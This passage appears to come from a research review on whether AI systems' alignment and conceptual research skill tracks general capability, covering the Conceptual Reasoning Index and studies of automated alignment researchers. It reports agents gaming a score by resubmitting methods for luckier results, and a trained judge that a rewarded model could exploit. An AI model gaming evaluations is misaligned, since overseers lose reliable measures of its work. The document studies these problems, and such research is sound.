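In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks track general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The first principal component explained about 71% of the variance, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between capability scores and scores on each safety benchmark, treating anything below 0.4 as low.

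Two common tests of alignment with human preferences followed capability closely in Ren and colleagues' data. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena. Chatbot Arena followed capability less closely than a typical capability benchmark, which should correlate at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71) with the capability component. The 0.84 figure is slightly inflated because each benchmark helps to determine the component. Ren and colleagues warned that a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing.

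*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* reported that other safety benchmarks' correlations with capability ranged from high to negative. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmarks would be independent of capability. That is a good reason to measure conceptual research skill instead of guessing how it relates to the general factor.

But these benchmarks test behaviour, not research skill. A model might flatter its users and still design an excellent experiment on flattery, or it might be honest but unable to test another model for honesty.

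### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

In August 2026, researchers at Redwood Research and Anthropic published the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which measures something much closer to alignment research skill (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). The CRI combines three benchmarks into one score, where 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score on every benchmark.

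| Benchmark | Weight | What the model has to do | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) | 60% | rate arguments against a position | 1,461 arguments |
| ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) | 20% | state beliefs and preferences that don't contradict one another | 567 checks |
| DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) | 20% | answer multiple-choice questions about decisions | 407 questions |

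ACCoRD checks whether the probabilities a model gives are consistent with the rules of logic and probability. For example, a model breaks a rule if it gives "A and B" a higher probability than A. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

The DTBench questions are about situations where someone can predict what the model will do, or where it deals with near copies of itself. The questions have correct answers, and the best models already answer nearly all of them correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 98%.

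LMCA comes closest to conceptual research. It is based on the idea that people can often agree on how good an argument is even when they disagree about the conclusion. The dataset contains 560 position texts on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI, along with 1,461 arguments against them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, in which language models wrote about half of the arguments.

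Experts rate each argument on seven scales, including how central its target is to the position, how successfully it attacks that target, and how good the argument is overall. Rating a short argument takes about 5 to 15 minutes. The researcher Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments, and other experts brought the total to 2,140 ratings. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave independent ratings and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them.

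One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. The first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and the second is that all her beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because the first premise only reports what somebody believes, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The same experts gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a different objection, that the moral claim is hidden in the second premise.

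Epoch AI explains that a model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Rating every argument 0.2 too high would therefore not lower a model's score.

### How models compare with expert judges

Claude Opus 5 had the highest CRI score in August 2026, at 73.6 ± 2.1. The practical maximum is about 91 because human ratings contain some noise. Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal judge to score about 85 on LMCA, which makes up 60% of the CRI, and a perfect score on the other 40% would bring the total to 91.

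Including DTBench makes the overall score look closer to the maximum than the scores on the harder benchmarks are. Opus 5 probably scored about 98 on DTBench, in which case its weighted average on LMCA and ACCoRD was only about 67 or 68, out of a maximum of about 89.

The 2025 version of the dataset allows a direct comparison between models and people. Cooper and colleagues used Emery Cooper's first ratings as the standard and measured how far other judges' ratings differed from them, averaged across the scales. GPT-5 was the best model at the time.

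| Second expert | Arguments rated by both experts | Second expert's error | GPT-5's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5's errors were roughly 30 to 50% larger than those of the second experts. A separate test on 52 arguments compared ratings with the experts' average after they had discussed their disagreements. The experts' initial ratings differed from that average by 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's by 0.169. This test somewhat favours the experts, because each of them helped set the average.

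Cooper and colleagues concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance. The experts were a small group of researchers who work together, and one of them supplied most of the ratings. A model that judged arguments better than this group would lose points wherever it disagreed with them, so the benchmark can show that models are approaching the group's level but not that they have surpassed it.

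### Conceptual judgement and general capability

The 2025 results cover 42 models. Cooper and colleagues gave each model a ranking error based on how often it preferred the worse of two arguments against the same position, with more weight on pairs that the experts had rated far apart. Random guessing gives an error of 0.173. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, and larger models better than smaller ones. They therefore concluded that conceptual judgement correlates with general capability.

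They did not calculate a correlation with the ECI, but six of their models can be matched with ECI scores in this report or in Epoch AI's data on record-setting models. The last column shows the error on the separate scales, as in the comparison with the experts.

| Model | ECI | Ranking error | Rating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| o3 | 147 | 0.094 | 0.236 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 0.115 | 0.319 |
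| o1 | 143 | 0.122 | 0.321 |
| GPT-5 mini | 142 | 0.103 | 0.291 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 130 | 0.103 | 0.290 |

The two models with the highest ECI are also the best judges. The other models' accuracy does not follow their ECI ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet does as well as GPT-5 mini despite an ECI 12 points lower. The rank correlation between ECI and accuracy is about 0.5 on either measure.

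The correlation for the last column depends a good deal on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is in the table. Epoch AI's score of 130 may belong to the June 2024 version, which had a rating error of 0.357, the worst in the group. Using that version raises the correlation to 0.83, but with only six models, the true correlation could still be anywhere from near zero to almost 1. The other models may also differ slightly in version or settings between the two sources.

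Another result from 2025 counts more clearly against premise 3. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of identical or closely related models, where only one model in each pair reasoned at length before answering. The reasoning version judged arguments better in six pairs and worse in three, and the average improvement was about 0.001. Yet reasoning models had driven the rapid rise in general capability since September 2024. The researchers' best guess is that companies had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that it didn't carry over to conceptual questions.

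That may be changing. In a small test reported in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave a rating straight away and 0.050 when it reasoned first. The test covered only one model, and the researchers elicited the two sets of ratings in somewhat different ways.

In the 2026 results, CRI scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening. The ECI record has followed a similar path, so the two must correlate strongly over time, but a shared trend is weak evidence that they also correlate among models of the same age.

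The ranking of the newest models is more informative. On many other benchmarks, the best models from Anthropic, Meta and Google were Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but on the CRI, each company had another model that scored higher. Fable 5 scored below Opus 5 even though Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5 refused to respond, which would tend to narrow the gap. Some of these differences could be noise, but they suggest that general capability is only a rough guide to conceptual judgement among models of the same age.

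Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA scores will begin to approach their ceiling around August 2027. The forecast described earlier predicted that AI would surpass committees of experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. If both forecasts are right, models will learn to judge arguments about as well as these experts within months of becoming expert at long software tasks. But the two forecasts use quite different standards, and the agentic-task forecast is also very uncertain.

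### Training a judge with a few hundred ratings

A model may have more conceptual skill than it normally shows. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to bring out this skill in Qwen 3.6-27B, a much weaker model than Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen to predict the experts' overall rating as a single digit, without writing any reasoning. This let them train on the ratings alone, so experts didn't have to write example answers, which would have taken far more work.

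They repeated the training on five different divisions of the data and tested each trained model on arguments it hadn't seen. Training improved the results every time and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8. For one of the five divisions, they also trained for longer on 262 arguments. The ranking error fell from 0.111 before training to 0.076 after three passes through the data and 0.053 after twelve.

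Most of the gain came from rejecting bad arguments. Before training, the model rated 29% of the worthless model-written arguments at 0.9 or higher, but only 10% of the worthless human-written ones. After training, it rated none of them that high. One explanation is that the original model overrated arguments written in fluent, confident prose. Another is that LMCA contains an unusual number of bad model-written arguments that AI judges overrate, because its makers used AI judges to select them.

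The trained model might have learned only to recognise a style. The 2025 paper warned of this shortcut because model-written arguments in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. To check, the researchers reworded the test arguments, and the improvement remained. Results on Mandarin translations were mixed after the shorter training but much better after the longer training. The model could still be relying on superficial features that survive rewording and translation.

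So a company may be able to fix part of any shortfall in conceptual judgement cheaply, without waiting for a more capable model. But the training teaches a model to agree with a particular group of experts, even where they share a mistake. The researchers also expect problems if developers use the trained model as a judge to reward another model, which could learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.

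Judging an argument is also easier than producing one. A researcher has to choose a question worth asking, find considerations that nobody has written down, and notice when a line of thought has failed. The LMCA data allow a partial test of these skills, in which one model writes a new argument against a position and a second model rates it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing arguments. Cooper and colleagues report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the test to the CRI, which currently covers only judging.

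### Automated researchers on measurable failures

Two studies from the summer of 2026 examined research output instead. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten alignment problems, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with harmful requests. For each problem, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could read one another's results.

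The agents tried to raise a score that combined three to five benchmarks for the problem. On each one, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

share = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general capability.

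On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced bad behaviour in nearly all of the open-ended conversations designed to provoke it.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

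The comparison favoured the agents, which could learn from each result and try again, while the human researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it did. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper, therefore calls the human ideas "one-shot". On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a researcher with a second attempt might have fixed that. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Both versions of the paper suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

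A second comparison is fairer to the human researchers. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which agents developed a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so starting from a human idea gave no measurable benefit on these problems.

The methods made the models worse at following instructions on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The capability check did not detect this because it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but none of these became a reported result.

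In an early experiment on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 (ECI 156) train an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 (ECI 158). In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought the unfinished model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is a small example of the feedback loop Carlsmith hopes for, in which an existing AI system helps people handle a stronger one. The score covers only the ten chosen problems, and the unfinished model had already received some alignment training.

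These results are good evidence that AI can do one part of alignment research, the part that is easiest to automate. People had already identified the failures, decided what counts as deception or flattery, and written the tests. The agents mostly worked with published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the approach of a single earlier paper.

Researchers have no benchmark score to improve for a failure that nobody has noticed yet. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so each test of a remedy would take much longer. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability.

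### Open-ended AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions without a benchmark and let them decide what would count as an answer. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. An author of each original paper reviewed the agent's version.

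The agents did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the project's collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors. Yet the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human researchers had first considered, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, badly designed experiments. Within ten hours they had settled on weaker goals, which they never seriously reconsidered. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

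The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults as the human experts. In about fifteen rounds of review, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. So AI systems may be able to judge research long before they can produce it, and they could score highly on CRI long before they can do useful conceptual work. But Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so the results can't rule out that the AI reviewers reject everything.

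The reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

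Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, which beat researchers' untested ideas on alignment problems with clear measures of success but failed at AI research that lacked such measures. How clearly success is defined seems to matter most, because we would expect the opposite results if general AI research were simply easier for AI than alignment research. Alignment research would then lag to the extent that it contains more open-ended work than general AI research does.

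Even the two questions that Kirgis and colleagues chose don't divide neatly into alignment and general AI research. The paper that scored 2 was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. Its agent produced a potentially interesting result about when fine-tuning makes a model broadly misaligned. The paper that scored 1 was about an ordinary machine learning problem, detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Two papers are also too few to show which field is harder for AI. Repeating the exercise with a dozen papers from each field, and with models of widely different capability, would be the first direct test of premise 3.
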